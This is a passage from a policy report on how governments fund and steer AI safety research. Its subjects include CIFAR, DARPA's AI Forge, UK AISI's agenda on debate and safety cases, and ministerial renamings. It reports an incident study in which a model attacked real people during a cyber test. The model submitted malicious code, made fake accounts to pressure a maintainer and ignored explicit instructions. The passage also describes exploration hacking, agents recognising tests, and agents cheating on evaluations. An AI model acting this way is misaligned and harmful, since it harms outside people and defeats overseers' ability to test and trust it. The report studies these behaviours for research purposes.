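The first ten projects were mostly technical. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes a plan by Alán Aspuru-Guzik of the University of Toronto to make automated chemistry laboratories safer, partly by fitting them with a recorder like an aircraft's black box. Gauthier Gidel of the Université de Montréal is building a tool that automatically attacks language models to find weaknesses for developers to fix. Yoshua Bengio, who also advises the Alignment Project, is training a model to infer the hidden reasons behind what people say, which he hopes to turn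 into a monitor for AI agents.

The two larger Solution Networks address existing problems. One works on AI systems that treat speakers of some dialects unfairly, and the other works on fake AI-generated evidence in court, according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*.

For the second Catalyst round, CIFAR required the lead applicant to come from the social sciences or humanities. The programme's research council and outside experts scored applications on potential effects on society (35%), originality and significance (25%), the applicants' record (15%), the feasibility of the plan (15%) and the mix of disciplines (10%). Winners must report after the first year and again within 45 days of finishing.

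*CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes the eight award winners. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of the University of Toronto will test whether repeated conversations with the same chatbot change voters' political attitudes more than a single conversation does. Michael Inzlicht, also at Toronto, will look for the point at which a medical chatbot's show of empathy leads people to trust it too much.

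Another of the eight directly concerns alignment. Clemens Possnig and his colleagues want to let communities steer a model's behaviour through methods such as quadratic voting, in which casting *n* votes on a question costs *n*² credits. A person with 100 credits could cast ten votes on one question or one vote on each of 100 questions. Because each extra vote on a question costs more than the last, people can show how strongly they feel, but dominating any one decision is expensive. The team also has to deal with people who try to manipulate the result.

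CIFAR gives the government some distance from individual awards, but it has its own outlook and network. All ten projects in the first round included at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a researcher whom CIFAR already supports through another federal programme. This may reflect how many of Canada's leading AI researchers hold these posts. But it makes it harder to know how much of the work would have happened without the awards, because these researchers are the most likely to find money elsewhere. The second round had different entry rules, and only two of its eight projects listed a chair.

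### American science and defence agencies

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA-led programme, in collaboration with US CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), on AI interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Interpretability research tries to explain why an AI system behaves as it does. Control research tries to keep a system within the limits its operators set, and adversarial robustness research tries to keep it working properly when someone is trying to fool or break it.

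DARPA's *AI Forge*, published in June 2026, sets out 15 research challenges, five for each of three subjects. One is how to find the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, when investigators cannot look inside the model. Another concerns agents that recognise when they are being tested, since good behaviour in tests may not predict what they will do in real use.

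A third challenge is to build a secure sandbox, a restricted environment for an agent that its operators do not fully trust. Checking every action before it happens would make the agent too slow to be useful. DARPA suggests requiring prior approval only for high-stakes actions and monitoring the rest as they happen or afterwards. For instance, an agent might read files freely but need permission to send one to another network.

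DARPA drew these problems largely from a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. It also spoke to people who had written the Action Plan. Researchers had little part in choosing the problems. DARPA plans to revise the list every six months.

DARPA says it uses public money because the challenges have no immediate commercial payoff, so private industry neglects them. The companies at the workshop had a financial interest in this claim, since they could gain by steering public money towards research they would otherwise have had to pay for. On its *AI Forge* programme page, DARPA tells companies that they can draw on "the nation's top university talent" and help shape how future AI systems are verified.

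Each university may submit only one five-page abstract per round, on one challenge. If it sends two, the organisers will evaluate only the first valid one, so a university with several strong groups has to choose between them before outside experts see their ideas. Riverside Research, which administers the process, passes the abstracts to a governing council. The council invites some teams to present and picks the winners, who get 12 months to produce results. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the programme's website, adds that the lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident, and that teams should release their work under an open-source licence.

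The first round limited budgets to $1.5 million, apparently per project, plus computing costs. In August 2026, 13 months after the Action Plan, the website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results, so spending on AI Forge research was probably still zero or nearly zero. Awards may have followed in the autumn. Neither DARPA's programme page nor NSF's *AI Forge* gives a total budget.

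US CAISI does not appear to give research grants. It helped develop AI Forge and is one of the sponsors, but the awards go through Riverside Research. Its budget of $10 million a year would also keep it from funding much on this scale, since six projects at the $1.5 million limit would leave only $1 million for its own staff.

DARPA also funds related work through its CLARA programme, which combines machine learning with rule-based reasoning. DARPA hopes this will produce systems that people can rely on for tasks such as complex medical decisions. Proposals were due in April 2026, and payments depend on demonstrations, reports and taking part in shared events, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*.

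NSF is a much larger funder of AI research in general, investing more than $700 million a year. Its *Super Intelligence* page now uses that term for AI because of an executive order from September 2026. Most of the money has other purposes, but some supports safety research that academics propose themselves. One early-career award funds work on models that can resist several kinds of attack at once, and on ways to certify that they will still do so when conditions change. NSF judged the proposal by its usual criteria of intellectual merit and wider benefit, and it did not have to match a list of official challenges.

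This design gives researchers the most freedom of any of these, but nobody is responsible for making sure that safety gets a steady share of funding. NSF ran a dedicated safety call, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in 2023 but has since archived it. Granted AI's commercial funding guide, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, found no evidence of a current round.

The table compares the five designs. Some of the weaknesses may be temporary, particularly in the newer schemes.

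| Design | Who chooses the problem | Who chooses the researcher | Who can stop the work | Weakness so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open calls (UK AISI) | Researchers, within UK AISI's themes | UK AISI, after outside review in the case of the systemic grants | UK AISI, by withholding monthly payments in the Challenge Fund | The first 20 grants used less than half of the money announced |
| Programme director (ARIA) | The director | The director, with ARIA's leaders | The director and ARIA's leaders | Teams spent months preparing for a grant that ARIA then cancelled |
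| Research charity (CIFAR) | Researchers, with a preference for government priorities | CIFAR, with outside experts | CIFAR, mainly by not extending short grants | Every project in the first round included someone CIFAR already supported |
| Defence-led partnership (AI Forge) | DARPA, NSF and US CAISI, with AI companies and security agencies | A governing council | Probably the sponsors, through one-year contracts | No active projects 13 months after the Action Plan |
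| General science grants (NSF) | Researchers | NSF | NSF | The dedicated safety call dates from 2023 |

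## How institutes decide which technical problems matter

Researchers who never apply for state money may still work on problems that an institute chose. An institute can publish a list of open questions, give away software for studying them, or report a finding that other people try to explain.

### What a research agenda does

In May 2025 UK AISI's alignment team explained how it chooses problems. It takes a proposed method for making AI systems safe, writes out the argument that would have to hold for the method to work, and looks for gaps. It then tries to restate each gap as a problem in an established field, so that a specialist can work on it without first becoming an expert on AI risk. UK AISI argued that researchers otherwise tend to choose problems that are elegant or easy to test and neglect the rest. It thought the known problems could occupy about ten times as many theorists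 as were then working on alignment.

The Alignment Project's agenda, published with the fund that summer, extended this approach to more fields. Its two overall questions were how to block dangerous actions, which UK AISI calls AI control, and how to build systems that don't attempt them. These questions were too broad for most mathematicians or economists to start work on, so UK AISI divided the agenda by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most practical.

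UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, for mathematicians who study machine learning, is about why a model that did well in training might act unsafely in a new setting. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, for economists, covers incentives that would lead AI agents to good outcomes even when the agents act strategically. Cognitive scientists can study the mistakes people make when they judge an AI system's work. Other parts cover information theory, reinforcement learning and experiments on existing models.

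UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* is one of the most detailed parts of its research agenda. Complexity theory is the study of how much computing a problem requires. The page has nine problem areas, most with a reading list and numbered tasks. One task involves a proof that uses an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially. UK AISI suspects that no fast algorithm could replace it, and invites readers to prove this or find a counterexample. Either result would count as progress, and a complexity theorist could recognize it.

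UK AISI warns readers not to treat the more detailed areas in its research agenda as more important, because the detail mostly reflects what its staff and collaborators had already worked on. But a newcomer with a free month will probably choose a numbered task with a reading list over a topic that gets one paragraph, so the agenda probably still steers people towards the team's own specialities.

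It is hard to show that an agenda changed what anyone did. In October 2025, Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University gave a talk, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, at UK AISI's alignment conference on the computational complexity of alignment. The agenda had already recommended one of his papers, so his talk isn't clear evidence that he followed the agenda, and at least some of the influence went from his work to the agenda.

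### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Much of the complexity page is about scalable oversight, the problem of rewarding an AI system for the right behaviour when people can't easily judge its work. For example, a company might ask an AI system whether a large program is safe to install, and get back a yes with an argument too long for any employee to check.

In debate, one AI system defends an answer and a second argues that it is wrong. The two keep narrowing their disagreement until it depends on one small claim, such as whether a particular line of code can run without a password. A person checks that claim and picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. If both debaters are good, one that lies should lose, because its opponent will steer the debate towards the weak point. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) compares this with Go, where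 a game follows only one of many possible sequences of moves, but the result is still evidence of which player is better.

In theory, debate lets a judge limited to fast computations get correct answers to any question in a class called NEXP, provided the debaters have unlimited computing power and can cross-examine each other. This class includes problems whose proposed solutions would take exponentially long to check directly. Real AI systems have limited computing power, though, which leads to a problem called obfuscated arguments.

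A dishonest debater might split its case that the program is safe into 1,000 steps, one of which is false, without knowing which one. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the false step either. If it has to challenge one step, a random pick has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. Checking all 1,000 would be slow but possible. However, if each step rests on another 1,000, and so on for ten levels, there are 10³⁰ claims at the bottom, too many to check. The dishonest debater then wins, and training rewards it for being confusing.

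A newer method called prover-estimator debate is meant to fix this. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability, so it can express doubt without locating the error. If the estimator gives each of 1,000 independent claims a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%.

The method requires the answer to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change it. The 1,000-step argument is very unstable, because raising each probability from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the overall chance from 37% to 90%. When a question is unstable, the method gives no answer, which is safe but doesn't help the company much. An argument supported by several independent pieces of evidence is more stable, because it can survive the loss of one. This leads to another problem on UK AISI's list,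 which is how to tell whether ten pieces of evidence from an AI system are independent or all come from the same source.

When UK AISI published the agenda, it thought every existing version of debate fell short in some way. Experimental results were also mixed. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate had made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, such as a text only the debaters could read. By May 2025, researchers had not found the same benefit when the debaters had little or no extra information. This matters because a very capable AI system might have the same documents as its judge but understand them better.

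### From a safety case to a list of gaps

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for a system that doesn't exist yet, an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They consider the danger that the agent would sabotage the research, for example by writing a paper with faked results.

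In the sketch, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It might run for 12 hours and do one or two weeks' worth of human work. It then sends out a report, and the company resets the data centre. The company trains the agent through debate and keeps retraining it while it is in use. To show that this arrangement is safe, a developer would have to defend four claims:

| Claim | Main gap | Who might help |
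|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate well | A way to rule out that it is avoiding strategies that would score highly | Learning theorists and people who study model internals |
| An agent that debates well gives mostly correct answers | A form of debate that defeats obfuscated arguments, and human judges without consistent biases | Complexity theorists and cognitive scientists |
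| Its error rate stays low during use | An alternative to retraining when a single error could be disastrous | Machine learning researchers |
| A small number of errors can't cause a disaster | Evidence of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Security researchers |

The first gap concerns what researchers call exploration hacking. For instance, an agent might never use its best counterargument in training, to hide it from people. Training can't reward an argument that the agent never tries, so the agent may appear to have stopped improving when it could do better. Buhl and colleagues had some ideas for detecting this but no reliable method.

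The fourth claim depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in one run and makes mistakes in 0.1% of them, or about ten. Buhl and colleagues treat each mistake as if the agent had chosen it to do as much harm as possible. The agent is very unlikely to succeed at sabotage that takes 50 bad actions, but the safety case fails if five are enough.

The sketch ends with five areas for further work: better forms of debate, experiments, exploration hacking, high-stakes uses, and how far honest answers lead to aligned behaviour. These are much easier to assign to people than the general aim of making AI safe. Buhl and colleagues said the sketch was the basis for the alignment part of UK AISI's agenda. They thought no one could make a strong argument for safety with the methods available at the time.

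One objection is that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without the engineering practice behind it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment safety cases mostly justify a finished system at the point of release. In established industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism is a fair warning to companies, which could easily treat a safety case as paperwork. It applies less well to Buhl and colleagues' sketch, which they wrote before the system existed and used to plan research. But the sketch barely covers the ordinary faults that engineers spend much of their time on, such as a badly configured data centre.

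### Inspect and other shared tools

Shared software influences how people study a problem. A researcher using Inspect, UK AISI's free evaluation software, supplies a set of tasks, a way for the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the results. Another laboratory can then run the same test on a different model, which makes the results easier to compare. UK AISI has added Inspect Scout, a free tool for analysing transcripts of what models did during a test, and published a guide to using it in February 2026.

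UK AISI also gives away individual tests, such as AgentHarm, which measures whether AI agents refuse harmful tasks. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* reports that AgentHarm has been downloaded thousands of times and cited by OpenAI and Anthropic. The citations are better evidence of influence, since people often download software they never use.

Free testing software such as Inspect helps some kinds of research much more than others. A team that wants to know how often a model deceives its user can write the tasks and get a percentage within days. Someone trying to prove a theorem about debate gets almost no help from it. The software therefore probably moves the field a little further towards questions that can be answered with a score.

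### The October 2026 incident study

An institute can also direct research by publishing a result that other researchers can't ignore. A recent example from UK AISI began with an accident. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. Agents in the test were supposed to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, but some had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5. If both organisations counted the same way, the other models account for one case in 79 runs.

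In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time but no longer is. Better isolation would have prevented the incident whatever the model tried to do, but the institute also wanted to know why the model had behaved this way.

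During the test, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. Agents on long tasks work from summaries of what they have done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

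With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. A mistaken belief therefore can't fully explain the attacks. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. Of the seven models in this part of the study, only Opus 5.5 did not.

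Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. For example, it concluded that the maintainer of a software project was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument like this, and all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary carelessness would probably also produce some errors in the other direction. Mythos 5 made these errors more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

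The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason models gave for holding back.

| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
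| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Some of these figures are misleading on their own. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mostly because it expected to fail, so a more capable model with the same attitude might attempt it. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% may be weak evidence of how it would act on the real internet. The newer Anthropic models scored very well, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in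 only 2% of its runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise other evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. This could change how other laboratories interpret their own tests, because an attack is easy to dismiss if the model thought nobody was real. The study also gives alignment researchers a well-defined question to investigate, which is why a model can state a limit correctly when asked but ignore it in the middle of a task. The researchers suspect that the models' safety training carries over poorly to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have enough information about how the companies trained the models to confirm this.

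Few outside groups could have done this work. The researchers had the original transcripts and could read the full written reasoning of models from two rival companies. The question came from an accident in the institute's own test, not from a published list or a plan made years in advance.

### How the choices compare with an expert survey

An institute's staff may be wrong about which problems matter, so comparing their choices with other specialists' views is useful. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded, each rating only the areas they knew about.

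Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance score measured how far they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability score measured how far they agreed that another $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two average scores to rank the areas.

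The table compares some of the results with work by state-funded bodies. The numbers in brackets show how many people gave a rating.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Examples of state-funded work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | UK AISI's research on forecasting test results |
| 2 | Tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | UK AISI's work on dual-use science, mostly unpublished |
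| 3 | Tests of deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | UK AISI's in-house teams |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | The Alignment Project and AI Forge |
| 5 | Cyber tests | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | UK AISI's suite of more than 80 automated tests |
| 8 | Security among multiple agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | ARIA's Scaling Trust |
| 10 | Conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | CIFAR's project on community voting |
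| Outside top 15 | Isolated and confidential computing | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | AI Forge's sandbox challenge |
| Outside top 15 | Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | – |

UK AISI's in-house work closely matches the areas at the top of the list. State bodies also support most of the other highly ranked areas, though that support ranges from a single project to a £50 million programme. The match is weakest in practical security engineering, such as controlling who can use a model or protecting the files that contain it. Respondents thought this work was very important but too difficult for $10 million and two years. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger coordinated programmes for it. ARIA's move into verified software is probably the closest to such a programme, but most institutes' grants are too small and too short for this work.

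The Alignment Project's emphasis on theory is harder to reconcile with the survey. Some of the lowest-ranked areas were in traditional machine learning theory, including how training algorithms favour some solutions over others. UK AISI chose three projects to illustrate its portfolio, and one of them, Silverstein and Ganguli's work on optimisers, is on almost exactly this topic. Respondents were also doubtful about iterated distillation and amplification, an alternative to debate. They rated it 4.00 for importance but only 3.22 for tractability.

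UK AISI can reasonably argue that a fund looking for underrated areas should expect to disagree with a survey of specialists. The two-year limit also puts theory at a disadvantage, because theory can take much longer to produce results. But UK AISI then can't cite agreement among experts as evidence for its theoretical bets, so it will have to justify them with results.

The survey is weak evidence for the exact order. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it full marks. If one of them had given it a 4, the area would have fallen to third. People who work on evaluations may also have rated evaluations highly because they know the subject best and would benefit from the funding. The general preference for practical testing is more believable, because it appears across many areas and the respondents agreed most closely about evaluation and monitoring. But their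 answers are almost two years old, and AI agents have changed a great deal since.

### Measuring danger and reducing it

The preference for testing in the survey could expose the institutes to the criticism that they spend more effort measuring danger than reducing it. UK AISI divides its research into risks and solutions. The research on risks covers cyberattacks, crime, autonomous systems and human influence, as well as general methods of measurement. The research on solutions covers safeguards, control and alignment. Even if UK AISI had paid for all of the original £15 million Alignment Project over two years, the project would have taken only about an eighth of the institute's annual budget. Some of the rest pays for in-house work on solutions, but outside alignment research was clearly a minor expense.

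A test alone doesn't make a model safer. UK AISI could show that Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of its simulated runs, but only Anthropic could retrain the model. A critic could reasonably say that public money should go to methods that developers can use, because there is already plenty of evidence that AI systems sometimes misbehave.

The argument for measuring first is that a government can't sensibly require a safeguard without knowing how serious the danger is or whether the safeguard works. UK AISI lists informing decision-makers as the first of its three main routes to impact. Companies have a commercial reason to build safer products, but less reason to publish embarrassing results about them. O'Brien and colleagues note that developers may even have an incentive to understate what their models can do, to meet regulatory standards. This makes independent testing a good use of public money.

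Testing can also lead directly to better protection. UK AISI's staff try to break companies' safeguards and report what they find, and they tested early versions of Anthropic's system for blocking dangerous requests. A company that learns about a weakness before release can fix it. The institute can help less when it finds a problem that nobody knows how to fix, such as the mismatch between Mythos 5's statements and its actions.

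The case for putting measurement first was strongest in 2023, when governments knew very little about AI systems. It is weaker now, partly because measurement has started to depend on alignment research. Capability tests measure what a model can do. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that an alignment test has to establish what a model will do when it has the chance to misbehave, and that such tests are still at an early stage. They become less reliable when models can recognise them. The newer Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but UK AISI can't yet tell whether they are safer or just better at noticing a test.

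## How ministers change an institute's priorities

Ministers decide what kinds of problem an institute may research, and its staff choose most of their own problems within those limits. The British and American governments have both changed the limits since 2025, and neither needed a new law to do it.

### How a minister redirects research

A minister can easily change an institute's name or its mandate, the official description of its job. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, he explained the change to the parliamentary committee that covered his department.

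Budgets are a slower way to change an institute's priorities, and they involve more people. British ministers can plan an institute's spending several years ahead. In the US, Congress controls the money. A law that authorises a sum only gives permission to spend it, and a second law has to provide the money. A president who wants faster change may find it easier to replace a research centre's leaders or change whom they report to.

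Someone who holds posts in both the government and an institute can take a worrying test result straight to the Prime Minister, but can also bring the Prime Minister's preferences straight back to the institute. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the Prime Minister's adviser on AI and the chief technology officer of UK AISI. The Cabinet Office then made her vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce.

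A government can stop an institute's staff from publishing some of their results. This most directly affects outside researchers, who can't build on results they haven't seen.

Ministers rarely have to forbid a subject to end an institute's work on it. Suppose a minister renames an institute and leaves bias out of its new mandate. The head of the bias team can no longer cite the mandate when she asks for another post, and when one of her researchers leaves, the vacancy goes to the cyber team. Two years later, the work on bias has stopped without anyone ordering it to. The effect of a renaming is therefore hard to trace, which is one reason to look at an institute's later work as well as the minister's statements.

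### From Safety to Security in the UK

Kyle (2025) told the committee that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. His department was addressing those through other schemes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. He created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and instructed the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also kept risks from the models themselves among the institute's subjects, though these have little to do with criminals or hostile states. Citing the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, he wrote that such risks might arise and that the country must not ignore them.

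On the same day, the government told Parliament in Kyle's *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". This was mostly true, but the institute's founding paper had listed bias among the societal effects it would test for, so the minister did remove part of the original plan. The table compares the founding plans with the work that followed the renaming.

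| Subject | Founding paper, 2023 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Kept |
| Crime | Part of misuse | New team with the Home Office |
| Bias | Included, under effects on society | Excluded by the minister |
| Manipulation | Included, under effects on society | Kept, as research on human influence |
| Safeguards | Included | Kept, with outside grants from March 2025 |
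| Loss of control | Included | Kept |
| Alignment | Not one of the four areas for early testing | Research agenda in May 2025; a £15 million fund in July 2025, later £27 million |

Alignment work clearly grew after the renaming, but it is less clear that the renaming caused the growth. The Alignment Project opened only five months later, so staff may have been planning it before then, and much of the £27 million came from outside the institute. By August 2026 the institute had also given up on holding a second round that year, and several of the people who ran the first had left.

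Some research was also relabelled as security work. The fund's first question was about threats to "collective security", a phrase likely to appeal to a security minister. Research on control fits that description easily, because monitoring an AI agent resembles ordinary computer security. The fund also supports economists and learning theorists, whose work is less closely related to security. These grants suggest that ministers did not want only conventional security research.

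Research on AI's wider effects on society did less well. UK AISI closed its systemic safety grants after awarding less than half of the announced money, and a month after the renaming it opened the Challenge Fund, which was more focused on security. The systemic grants had never been mainly about bias, so the renaming may not be why they ended, but the money still moved in the direction Kyle had described. His instruction about foreign models also had results, including the institute's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

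The next change came in Andy Burnham's first week as prime minister, when he split responsibility for technology across government. Experts were divided about the results, according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026). Seven weeks later, ministers admitted that parts of the old technology department still had no new home, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026). UK AISI did have one, which the government had named on the day it announced the break-up.

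The Cabinet Office now leads on getting civil servants to use AI, so the same department promotes the technology and houses UK AISI, which looks for its faults. This isn't entirely new, since DSIT, the institute's previous department, also wanted growth from AI, but UK AISI is now much closer to the Prime Minister.

So far the move doesn't seem to have silenced anyone. In October the institute published its study of the July cyber test that went wrong, which embarrassed its hosts as well as the AI companies. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the Prime Minister on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day.

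### The American centre's new mandate

*Wired* reported in March 2025 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of the US AI Safety Institute, had sent research partners a new agreement. It dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and asked partners to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". In June the US government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

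An instruction about wording can change the research itself or only how researchers describe it. Someone who studies why face recognition fails more often on darker skin could rename the project "accuracy under varied conditions" and continue the same work. But a doctoral student choosing a topic would see which words the government wanted and might choose a different topic. The wording of the agreement doesn't show how often either happened.

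The centre's priorities are easier to see. NIST (2026) listed five in March:

- spreading AI through the US economy
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting it from adversaries

Only the last two items in the list are clearly about safety or security, and none mentions loss of control. The centre also renegotiated older testing agreements with companies to match the commerce secretary's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

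The second renaming was much less important. At the end of September 2026, President Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence" (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). Agencies then adopted the term. A State Department cable applied it to emails, speeches and official titles but left legal language alone (DiMolfetta and Heckman, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, 2026). US CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Purdue University's partner page, *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, preserves the centre's earlier mission sentence, which differs from the current one only in saying "AI" instead of "SI".

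NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the full mandate, which makes the centre industry's main point of contact for testing. Staff are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. They are also to look for back doors in rival countries' systems and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. This last task is advocacy, and it can conflict with testing, because finding a serious fault in an American model gives foreign regulators a reason to restrict that model.

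Some of the centre's technical work still resembles the safety research of 2023. Its research blog covers AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which is a problem for both alignment and measurement. NIST is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance about measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than without it. If 10 of 100 novices can complete a laboratory task with a search engine and 25 of 100 can do it with an AI model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Methods like this are useful to any tester, regardless of what a government calls the subject.

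### Who leads it and what it can spend

US CAISI had at least three heads between April and July 2026. The first, the AI researcher Collin Burns, was removed after four days. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote that many people attributed the removal to the administration's hostility towards Burns's former employer, Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, succeeded Burns and resigned after three months.

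Khanna also cited reports that the White House had forced Fall to leave, but a Commerce Department official told Bennet that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. More than three months later, the centre still had only an acting head.

Meanwhile, the White House was taking more control of the centre. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to them, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story in The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

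That explanation is plausible, because test results are of little use if policymakers don't hear about them. But the staff now have many people to satisfy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that Trump announced the force in early October. The same month, he made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar.

US CAISI's funding has not kept pace with this attention. NIST is putting $20 million, twice US CAISI's annual budget, into two centres that will promote AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure. The House bill that would establish US CAISI in law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure.

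He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The centre has already lost staff, according to ABC News.

### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026, officials including Cairncross told US CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal story. Testing would continue inside government. Officials were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

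*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) dates from 2 June. According to a letter to the White House from Budd (2026), a Republican senator, it requires the Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. One of the two, the director of the National Security Agency, decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The job of informing the field has therefore partly moved from a standards body to an intelligence agency, which, unlike the standards body, doesn't normally publish its work.

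One reasonable argument for some secrecy is that a detailed report on which model is best at breaking into hospital networks would help hospitals but also help criminals choose a model. Budd accepted the need to protect critical systems but still asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible, because outside researchers use its findings and the centre had warned businesses in its reports about flaws in Chinese models.

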